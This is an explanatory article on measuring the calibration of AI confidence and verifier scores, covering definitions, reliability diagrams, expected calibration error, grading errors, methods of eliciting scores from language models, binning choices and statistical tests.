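# Testing the calibration of AI confidence and verifier scores, from discrete answers to bounding boxes and actions

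## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to forecasts and how often those forecasts come true. An AI system that answers a question, draws a box around a pedestrian in a photograph or moves a robot arm can attach a confidence score to that output. The score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the output is correct. Scores of 0.8 are calibrated if 80% of the outputs that receive them are correct. If only 60% are correct, the scores are too high.

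### The definition

Write C for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a correct output and Y = 0 for a wrong one. The score is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c.

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value c, a fraction c of the outputs scored c are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives essentially this definition for networks that classify images and documents. It adds that no real system is perfectly calibrated and that no finite test can compute calibration exactly, because a score can take infinitely many values. Testers therefore group outputs with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the fraction of its outputs that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two.

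The definition of calibration applies to sets of outputs. A single output scored 0.7 is either right, making the score 0.3 too low, or wrong, making it 0.7 too high. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) uses this example to show why one output cannot test a score, and contrasts it with ten outputs scored 0.7, of which seven are right. Ten outputs are still very few, because a model that is right only half the time would get seven or more right about 17% of the time by luck.

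The definition also doesn't require each output to have a "true" probability of being correct. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) makes this point about rain. We can count how many days in Denver with a 30% forecast were wet, even though nobody can say what the real chance of rain was on any one of them.

Whether a model is calibrated depends on which outputs are counted. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. On an even mix of the two, it is calibrated. But its confidence is too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones, so if users start sending mostly hard questions, it will no longer be calibrated, even though the model itself has not changed. Dawid gives a similar example of a forecaster who ignores yesterday's weather and can be calibrated over all days but miscalibrated on days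 that follow rain.

A score is overconfident when it is higher than the share of outputs with that score that are correct. People are often overconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviews studies in which people answer general-knowledge questions and judge their chance of being right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a similar study, reports that on moderately difficult questions, people are typically right on only 75% of the answers to which they assign a probability of 0.9. A score is underconfident when it is too low, such as 0.6 on answers that are right 80% of the time. A model can be overconfident in one part of its range and underconfident in another. Even a low score can be overconfident, for example if only one in fifty outputs scored 0.1 is correct.

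### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A less accurate model can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. The weaker model gets 60 right. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of those are right. Both scores match the share of correct answers, so this model is calibrated. The stronger model gets 90 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, which would be calibrated only if it made about one error instead of ten.

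The stronger model's score also fails to distinguish the ten errors from the correct outputs, so it lacks discrimination. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.81 for the weaker model and 0.5, which is chance, for the stronger.

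Neither calibration nor the ability to separate correct answers from errors guarantees the other. Changing the stronger model's constant score from 0.99 to 0.9 makes it perfectly calibrated, but the score still doesn't help find the errors. Dawid gives the similar example of a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day. Halving all the weaker model's scores preserves their ranking but makes them miscalibrated, because answers scored 0.45 are now right 90% of the time.

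Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two language models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one model's confidence tracks its correctness, because low confidence then flags that model's errors. This is a common argument for calibration, but calibration alone is not enough to flag errors, since either model would be calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 0.9. The model also needs discrimination, which means that it tends to give higher scores to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

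Accuracy still matters when all 100 questions need an answer, and the stronger model is then the better choice regardless of its confidence scores. If some questions can be left unanswered, a user could rely on the weaker model's 50 high-scoring answers, which are right 90% of the time, the same rate the stronger model reaches on all 100.

Guo and colleagues found a real example on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the less accurate of two networks was better calibrated. LeNet-5, an old five-layer design, misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet-110, a much deeper network, misclassified only 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

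### What people use the number for

A system mostly uses a confidence score to decide whether to act on an output, withhold it or ask a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the road. Similarly, a diagnostic network with low confidence should pass the case to a doctor. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe chains of language models in which one plans, another looks things up and a third carries out the plan. Confidence determines whether the chain proceeds, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake in one component affects all the later steps.

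The value of a confidence score matters when it is used to decide whether to act or ask for help. Suppose a correct action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9. If the output is correct with probability p, acting on it gains p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.9. If a person can check the output for half a unit and always gets it right, asking always gains 0.5, so acting alone is better on average only when p exceeds 0.95.

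If an overconfident model assigns 0.97 to outputs that are right 80% of the time, a system that follows the rule acts on every one of them and loses an average of one unit per output. Underconfidence also does harm, though usually less visibly. If outputs scored 0.85 are right 99% of the time, the system keeps checking them and gains 0.5 per output, when acting would have gained an average of 0.9.

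If a score ranks outputs well, the user can choose a cut-off by trial. With a labelled sample, the user finds the raw score at which 95% of outputs are correct and acts on outputs that score above it. This amounts to calibrating the score at one point. When the consequences of a mistake change, the user needs a different cut-off and has to go back to the labelled data.

### Where scores come from

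The score may come from the model that produced the output or from a verifier that grades the output afterwards. The verifier can be a second model or the same model run in a separate checking step.

A tester can get a language model's own confidence in two main ways. The first uses the probability the model computes for each token, the small unit of text it generates. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The second is to prompt the model to write out how confident it is, in words or digits, which is called stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusals as a signal of confidence, since users read them that way. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated therefore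 has to specify which signal the tester used.

A verifier score is often used only to rank answers. If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and the verifier picks the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, leaves the choice unchanged. The verifier can therefore grade from 1 to 10 or return a raw network output such as −2.3, but a grade of 7 out of 10 does not necessarily mean that 70% of such solutions are correct.

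Even a score between 0 and 1 may not behave like a probability. An image classifier computes a logit for each class, which is a raw number of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. ResNet-110's confidences came from a softmax and were still far too high. The only way to find out whether a score behaves like a probability is to compare it with outcomes.

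### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies long before anyone did so for neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for the US Weather Bureau, noted that forecasters who knew how they were graded could forecast whatever would get a good grade instead of what they expected. He proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, under which forecasters do best by giving honest probabilities. He also compared the probabilities in 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. The two were related, but he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Brier warned that a close match would not be enough to show that forecasts are useful, because the most useful forecasts are near 0 or 1, and a forecaster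 may rarely give any.

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* notes that this gave meteorology very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had checked in detail, which no other field had. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Part of the reason may be that forecasters find out the next day whether it rained.

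Dawid's 1982 article gave the frequency definition in the form that people still quote. Its main result is a proof that a forecaster who updates his probabilities consistently as outcomes come in must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory of rational belief. It is also a good reason to check calibration against a record of outcomes.

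Guo and colleagues made calibration a popular subject in machine learning. They were surprised to find modern neural networks poorly calibrated, because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. They explained the result by how networks are trained. Training reduces a penalty, the loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the right class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do this. They found that greater depth, greater width and weaker regularization (the constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) were associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have shown that these caused it. Lane counts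 82 calibration metrics, with about ten new ones a year since the paper by Guo and colleagues, and cites Peter Flach's reminder that calibration research is older than machine learning.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate recent designs were also among the best calibrated. Many readers had concluded from Guo and colleagues that networks become more accurate at the expense of calibration, but this no longer held as a general rule. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on images like those they had trained on, but they were better calibrated on unfamiliar or corrupted images. Model size and the amount of training data could not fully explain the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suspected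 that architecture was responsible.

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy reliably indicates its calibration, so someone has to measure it for each new model. Developers of language models seldom publish this measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

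### What event the score refers to

Everything so far assumes that an output is either correct or wrong. This is true of multiple-choice answers, and usually of short factual answers and the final results of sums. When a model spreads its probability over several possible answers, most tests look only at the answer with the highest probability. Lane lists stricter versions, which require the probability of each class to be calibrated separately, or the whole set of probabilities to be calibrated jointly. These matter when an unlikely answer would have serious consequences. For example, a doctor who reads "benign, 0.9" also needs to know whether the 0.02 next to "malignant" can be trusted.

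Other outputs are judged by how close they are to the true value. A prediction that tomorrow's high will be 65°F will almost never be exactly right, so a confidence of 0.8 in it has no meaning without a stated margin. Weather forecasters dealt with this by giving ranges, as in Dawid's example of a 75% probability that the day's maximum in Denver will lie between 63 and 67°F. Such forecasts are calibrated if 75% of the ranges contain the actual temperature. Statisticians call this share coverage.

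A predicted box around an object in an image raises the same difficulty in two dimensions. Testers usually measure how well it fits the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a model gives each of 100 boxes a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 55 reach 0.75. The score is calibrated if a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5, but badly overconfident if the box must reach 0.75. Lane treats metrics for object detection as a separate family from those for classifiers.

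The event is even harder to define for a robot's movement. It could be the gripper ending up within a centimetre of where a human operator would have put it, the robot picking up the cup, or the robot finishing the whole task that includes picking up the cup. An error of two centimetres may be acceptable when the robot is handling a cup but too large when it is handling a key.

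## Deciding what counts as correct and obtaining a score

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each output. Before computing any metric, the tester has to decide what "correct" means, who judges it and how to get a score out of the model. Each decision can change the result.

### Choosing the event

A score can be calibrated for one unit of output and badly wrong for another, just as a box's score can be calibrated at one IoU threshold and overconfident at another. Suppose a model solves problems in ten steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent. A confidence of 0.98 is calibrated for single steps but much too high for whole solutions, only 82% of which are free of mistakes. The same choice between scoring the parts and scoring the whole arises for a biography with many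 claims, a photograph with many boxes, or a robot episode with many movements.

A model's confidence score can describe one answer or the model's chance of getting the question right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues defined a measure for each in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a specific answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that an answer sampled from the model will be correct. If a model answers a question ten times and is right six times, the ideal P(IK) is 0.6. The ideal P(True) is 1 for each of the six right answers and 0 for each of the four wrong ones.

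When the tester takes the score also matters. A score taken before the model answers can only describe its chance of success. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) collects confidence before and after the model solves a problem, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) obtains scores throughout a model's reasoning, even before it has settled on an answer. Testers should analyse scores from different moments separately, because pooling them would mix different events and count a long chain of reasoning many times.

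### Choosing the rule and the grader

Grading even a short factual answer requires a rule for comparing it with the reference answer. Exact match rejects "George Washington" if the reference is "Washington". A looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would accept "either Paris or London" when the reference is "Paris". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded the same answers from five open language models under both kinds of rule. On three question sets, average accuracy was 49.3% under the looser rule and 38.7% under exact match. A score that was already too high under the looser rule would look too high by about 11 more percentage points under exact match.

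People are the most reliable graders of free text, but they are expensive. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 (91%) relied on automated grading. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgments. The most common grader was another language model, and others compared words or measured similarity of meaning.

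Grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of its answers are right, so its confidence is calibrated. If the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The model then appears overconfident by 9 percentage points, and a tester who lowers its confidence to 0.81 makes its calibration worse.

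Graders also accept wrong answers. If a grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then for answers with a true accuracy of a,

measured accuracy = s·a + f·(1 − a).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a group of answers that is 90% right appears to be 82% right, and a group that is 10% right appears to be 18% right. A perfectly calibrated score therefore looks overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom. If the tester knows s and f, solving for a recovers the true accuracy:

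a = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this kind of bias using a human-labelled sample. Their error margins also account for the sample's limited size.

A single pair of error rates may not be enough for a calibration test, because a grader's error rates can differ between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For example, long answers tend to have a low total probability, and a grader that compares words may also wrongly reject more of them. The low scores then appear to predict errors, even though those answers were correct. Ilia and Aziz cite Santilli and colleagues, who found that answer length can bias both the scores and the grading in this way.

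To measure how much automated grading distorts the evaluation of confidence scores, Ilia and Aziz collected human labels for four small language models' answers to factual questions. They ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC under the human labels and then under automated graders. The scores that did best under human labels tended to drop most under automated graders. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, stated confidence ranked first under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average under graders that agreed well with people, and by 0.22 under mediocre ones. For a Qwen model on the same questions, the worst of the seven scores gained 0.29 under the poorest graders and often ranked first.

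A grader's agreement with people only roughly predicted these distortions. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend comparing not only the human and automated labels but also the confidence results under each. They found that 100 human labels for each model and question set were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. A sample of that size is less adequate for the correction above, because an error rate of 10% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

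Some ways of checking whether grading errors affect a result take less work. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct self-evaluations than for incorrect ones. This conclusion held when 10–30% of the graders' labels were flipped at random, and the difference was only 0.008 where all the graders agreed. The agreement check is more convincing, because random flips tend to shrink a real difference anyway.

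### Five ways to obtain a score

The main methods differ in the access they need and in what they cost.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none if read while the model answers |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short call per answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | One full answer per additional sample |
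| Classifier on activations | The model's internal activations and a set of graded answers | Training, then almost none |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36. Many testers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.95 in this example. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Instinct vs. Reflection* that standard programming interfaces return token probabilities even for some closed models.

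Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability between them although both are right. Lettered options avoid this problem because each answer is a single token, and the tester can divide the chosen letter's probability by the total for all the letters.

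Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) for questions without listed options. The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The tester records the probability the model assigns to "True". This measures the model's assessment of the answer rather than the likelihood of its wording. The models tended to assign too high a probability to their own answers. Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, and showing a model several of its other attempts also helped it judge the proposed answer.

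Stated confidence is simpler to collect. Kim and Kang used a prompt by Tian and colleagues that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Sometimes the reply contains no number. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, got a usable number from only 72% of Qwen3-14B's outputs on one question set. They left the missing cases out of their metrics, whereas Dang and colleagues recorded them as 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Leaving cases out makes a model look better if it tends to omit the number on questions it gets wrong. Recording them as 50 makes part of the result depend on the tester's choice.

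To measure agreement, the tester asks the model the same question repeatedly with random sampling and counts how often each answer comes up. If seven of ten samples are "Paris", the score for "Paris" is 0.7. With free text, the tester also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. Agreement measures consistency, so a wrong answer the model gives every time gets a score of 1.

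The last method trains a classifier, or probe, on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Xi and colleagues ran two reasoning models on 10,000 trivia questions, graded the answers and recorded the activations just before each answer began. They fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the answer is correct. Across four question sets, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B, on questions like those used to train the probe, the ECE was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the model answered only 6.6% correctly, and the ECEs were 0.075 and 0.661.

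This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers and stated confidence was not. The advantage persisted on question sets the probe had not trained on, but the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. On mathematics problems it still ranked answers usefully, but its values were no longer calibrated. For a model that forecasts events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a smaller advantage, with an ECE of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence.

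### How the protocol changes the result

Researchers disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang tested how much the measurement procedure affects the comparison. They used five open models and four question sets, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence in a single reply. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probability. In one condition that text was the question alone, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability.

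The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the scores were too low on average in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by an average of 0.287. With the bare question, the size of that difference averaged 0.304, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice between the two scores. In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching prompts changed which score was better calibrated.

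The ranking of the answers also changed, which rescaling the scores could not have caused. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the full prompt, above the 0.702 for stated confidence.

Kim and Kang then added the parts of the prompt one at a time. Most of the shift in ranking appeared when they added an instruction to give only a short answer, and asking for a probability made little difference. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. The shift was at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters. With lettered options, it was small for four of the five models. A cut-off chosen under one prompt may fail under another. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and advise testers to read the score under the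 same prompt the system will use.

Minor rewordings have much less effect. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", with 11 models and ten kinds of score. On a set of science questions, when the answer's meaning stayed the same, the standard deviation of a score across versions averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the kind of score. This is compatible with Kim and Kang's result, because all ten versions asked for a concise answer, and adding that request to a bare question made most of the difference in Kim and Kang's test.

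A score can also be too steady. Xia and colleagues found that most scores hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. On the science questions, stated confidence differed by only 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, compared with 0.18 more for P(True). Ordinary calibration tests can miss this weakness. In a simulation, they gave every answer to a question the same score, the probability of getting that question right. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it could not separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

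Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have a similar weakness. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced the answer in a model's output with a different one and measured the model's stated confidence again. For Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence hardly changed in 58–72% of comparisons, depending on the question set. For a version with extra training to improve its calibration, the figure was 78–89%. Yang and colleagues also hid increasing amounts of the reasoning from both models. Confidence fell slightly at first, then rose when they hid all of it.

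Confidence can also differ when the answer stays the same. Dang and colleagues found that a vision-language model may state high confidence in an option to which it gives a low token probability. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed that small, deliberate changes to an image can alter the confidence without changing the answer. After changing a system, the tester therefore has to check the scores as well as the answers.

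### What a test report must state

Kim and Kang provide a checklist for reporting confidence scores. Adding the choices about events, graders and missing scores, a report should state:

- the unit judged, and whether the score refers to a particular output or to the model's chance of success;
- the rule for correctness, who or what applied it, and how often that grader disagreed with people;
- the model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings that produced the outputs;
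- the moment at which the tester took the score, the method, and the full prompt for that step;
- the details specific to the method, such as how the tester combined token probabilities, the number of repeated samples or the training data for a probe;
- the number of outputs without a score, and how the tester handled them;
- the formula for the calibration error, a ranking measure such as AUROC, and the margin of error for both.

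## Drawing a reliability diagram and measuring the calibration gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only five confidence values. Grouping its answers by confidence gives this table:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
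| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Average 0.82 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

### Reading the diagram

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram to tables that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. All five points in the example lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident, and their distance from it grows as confidence rises. Points above the diagonal show underconfidence. If 8 of the 10 answers with confidence 0.55 had been right, the first point would have been at 0.80, well above the diagonal.

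The points still rise from left to right, from 0.50 to 0.75, so answers with higher scores are right more often. If the points formed a flat line, the score would not help find the errors.

When a group covers a range of scores, Lane recommends placing its point at the group's average confidence instead of the middle of the range. Suppose every score between 0.9 and 1.0 is 0.99, and 97% of those answers are right. The model is slightly overconfident, but a point drawn at 0.95 would lie above the diagonal and make the model look underconfident.

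The diagram should also show how many answers each point stands for, because 10 answers and 40 answers otherwise look the same. Error bars help, and their length can be set by the standard error of a group's accuracy, which is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a measured on n answers. This is 0.16 for the group at 0.55 and 0.07 for the group at 0.95. The gap of 0.05 on the left could easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.20 on the right is almost three standard errors.

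### From the diagram to one number

To average the gaps, the ECE weights each group by its share of the answers. With N answers in B groups, and n answers in group b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

In the example this gives

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

Subtracting the overall accuracy of 0.68 from the average confidence of 0.82 also gives 0.14, but only because all five gaps have the same sign. If half the answers were scored 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, the difference between the averages would be 0 and the ECE would be 0.2. The signed difference is still worth reporting because the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the absolute value of the signed difference is smaller than the ECE, the model is overconfident in some parts of its confidence range and underconfident in others.

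Other versions combine the same gaps differently. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.20, and suits cases in which one badly calibrated range could do serious harm. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root:

√(0.1 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.20²) = 0.152.

Squaring the gaps before averaging them gives more weight to large gaps. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses this version because extremely poorly calibrated predictions tend to be the most harmful. Papers call both the squared and absolute versions expected calibration error (ECE), so an ECE figure is hard to compare with others unless the paper gives its formula.

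These numbers describe only the answer the model chose. To check the probabilities of all the classes, the tester measures the calibration error for each class and averages the results. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) call this marginal calibration in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. The average can understate the error when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the average probability is 0.001, and thousands of tiny gaps dilute the few that matter. One remedy Lane describes is to leave out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

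A low ECE does not show that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones, so testers also report the Brier score or AUROC.

### Choosing the groups

The example needs no choice of groups because the model uses only five values. Most token probabilities and probe scores are distinct, so the tester has to choose group boundaries. Equal-width groups divide the scale into ranges such as 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. They are easy to read, but when most scores are high, the lower groups may be nearly empty. Equal-size groups each contain the same number of answers, but they cover wide ranges where scores are rare. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-size groups gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) uses equal-size groups for robot trials.

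The number of groups also affects the ECE, because opposite errors within a group cancel. Suppose ten of the 20 answers in the example's middle group had a score of 0.72 and the other ten had 0.78, instead of all 20 having 0.75. Nine of the first ten were right, and four of the other ten were. The group as a whole still has an average confidence of 0.75, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.10. Measured separately, the first ten are underconfident by 0.18 and the other ten overconfident by 0.38, an average gap of 0.28. Splitting the group raises the ECE from 0.14 to 0.176.

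Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping scores can make the measured calibration error smaller than the true error but never larger. They also constructed cases in which the measured error is 0 although the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the effect in practice, they measured the root-mean-square calibration error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs. The error was about 0.02 with 15 groups, a common choice, and at least twice as large with more groups.

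But with more groups, each holds fewer answers, so its accuracy depends more on luck. The split above leaves only ten answers on each side, so some of the extra error may not be real. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the number of answers. Their method, ECE-sweep, keeps increasing the number of equal-size groups as long as accuracy never falls from one group to the next. It assumes that the model's true accuracy rises with its confidence. This is reasonable for most trained classifiers, but the method would hide a real reversal like the one between 0.72 and 0.78. Lane cites a test on 5,000 data points in which cross-validation, a way of choosing settings on held-out data, selected 14 groups, which is within the usual range of 10 to 20.

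### How much of the gap is luck

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of 0. A group of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 0.75 usually won't have exactly 15 right, and the ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. If the answers are independent and the score c is calibrated, the accuracy of a group of n answers with that score has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n). Under the normal approximation, the average absolute deviation is about 0.80 times that.

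| Confidence | Answers | Average gap from luck | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.126 | 0.013 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

A perfectly calibrated model with these group sizes would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.06. Its average maximum calibration error would be about 0.19 by the same approximation, so the 0.20 in the example is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

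The part of the ECE due to chance is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of groups to answers. With the same five groups, a tester would need about 4,100 answers to bring it down to 0.01. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a million tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 answers in 15 equal-width groups, and the ECE was consistently well above 0. Lane, drawing on their work, says that even with better estimators a tester needs at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to detect one of 2 points.

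A small difference in ECE between two models on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated. An ECE from 200 answers can't be compared directly with one from 10,000, because random variation tends to inflate the ECE more on the smaller test.

#### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to another. The tester draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. For the signed gap in the example, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.23.

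Bootstrapping tends to overstate the ECE itself, because resampling adds random error to what the original sample already contains. In the example, the resampled ECEs average about 0.16, above the original 0.14, which was itself probably too high. Since an ECE can't be negative, the bootstrap interval will also nearly always exclude 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The interval is therefore useful for showing the spread, but not for deciding whether a model is calibrated. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, derive intervals for the squared ℓ2 version of the ECE that allow for the different behaviour of calibrated and miscalibrated models.

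The calculations so far assume independent answers. Suppose the 100 answers are five attempts at each of 20 questions. If all five attempts at a question get the same score and are right or wrong together, the 100 answers contain only as much information as 20 independent ones. Chance variation in the ECE is then √5, or about 2.2, times as large, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.14, the same as the measured value. The tester therefore draws whole questions, with all their attempts, instead of single answers. Boxes from the same photograph and repeated robot episodes on the same task are likewise drawn together.

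#### Testing for perfect calibration

A hypothesis test estimates how often a perfectly calibrated model would get a result at least as bad as the one observed. The simplest method is to simulate such a model. The tester keeps the 100 scores, marks each answer as right with a probability equal to its score, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this many times shows which ECE values chance alone can produce. In the example, fewer than one simulated test in 500 should reach 0.14, so the overconfidence is very unlikely to be due to chance if the answers are independent.

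The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is popular in medicine, needs no simulation. It divides each squared gap by the variance that luck would produce and adds up the results:

Σ n_b · (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² / (confidence_b · (1 − confidence_b)).

If the model is calibrated, each group adds 1 on average, so five groups should total about 5. The example totals 38.5, of which 33.7 comes from the group at 0.95. A calibrated model would get about 38 of that group's 40 answers right and would be extremely unlikely to get only 30. Spiegelhalter's test doesn't use groups, but Lane reports that it was less sensitive than the grouped test in a comparison.

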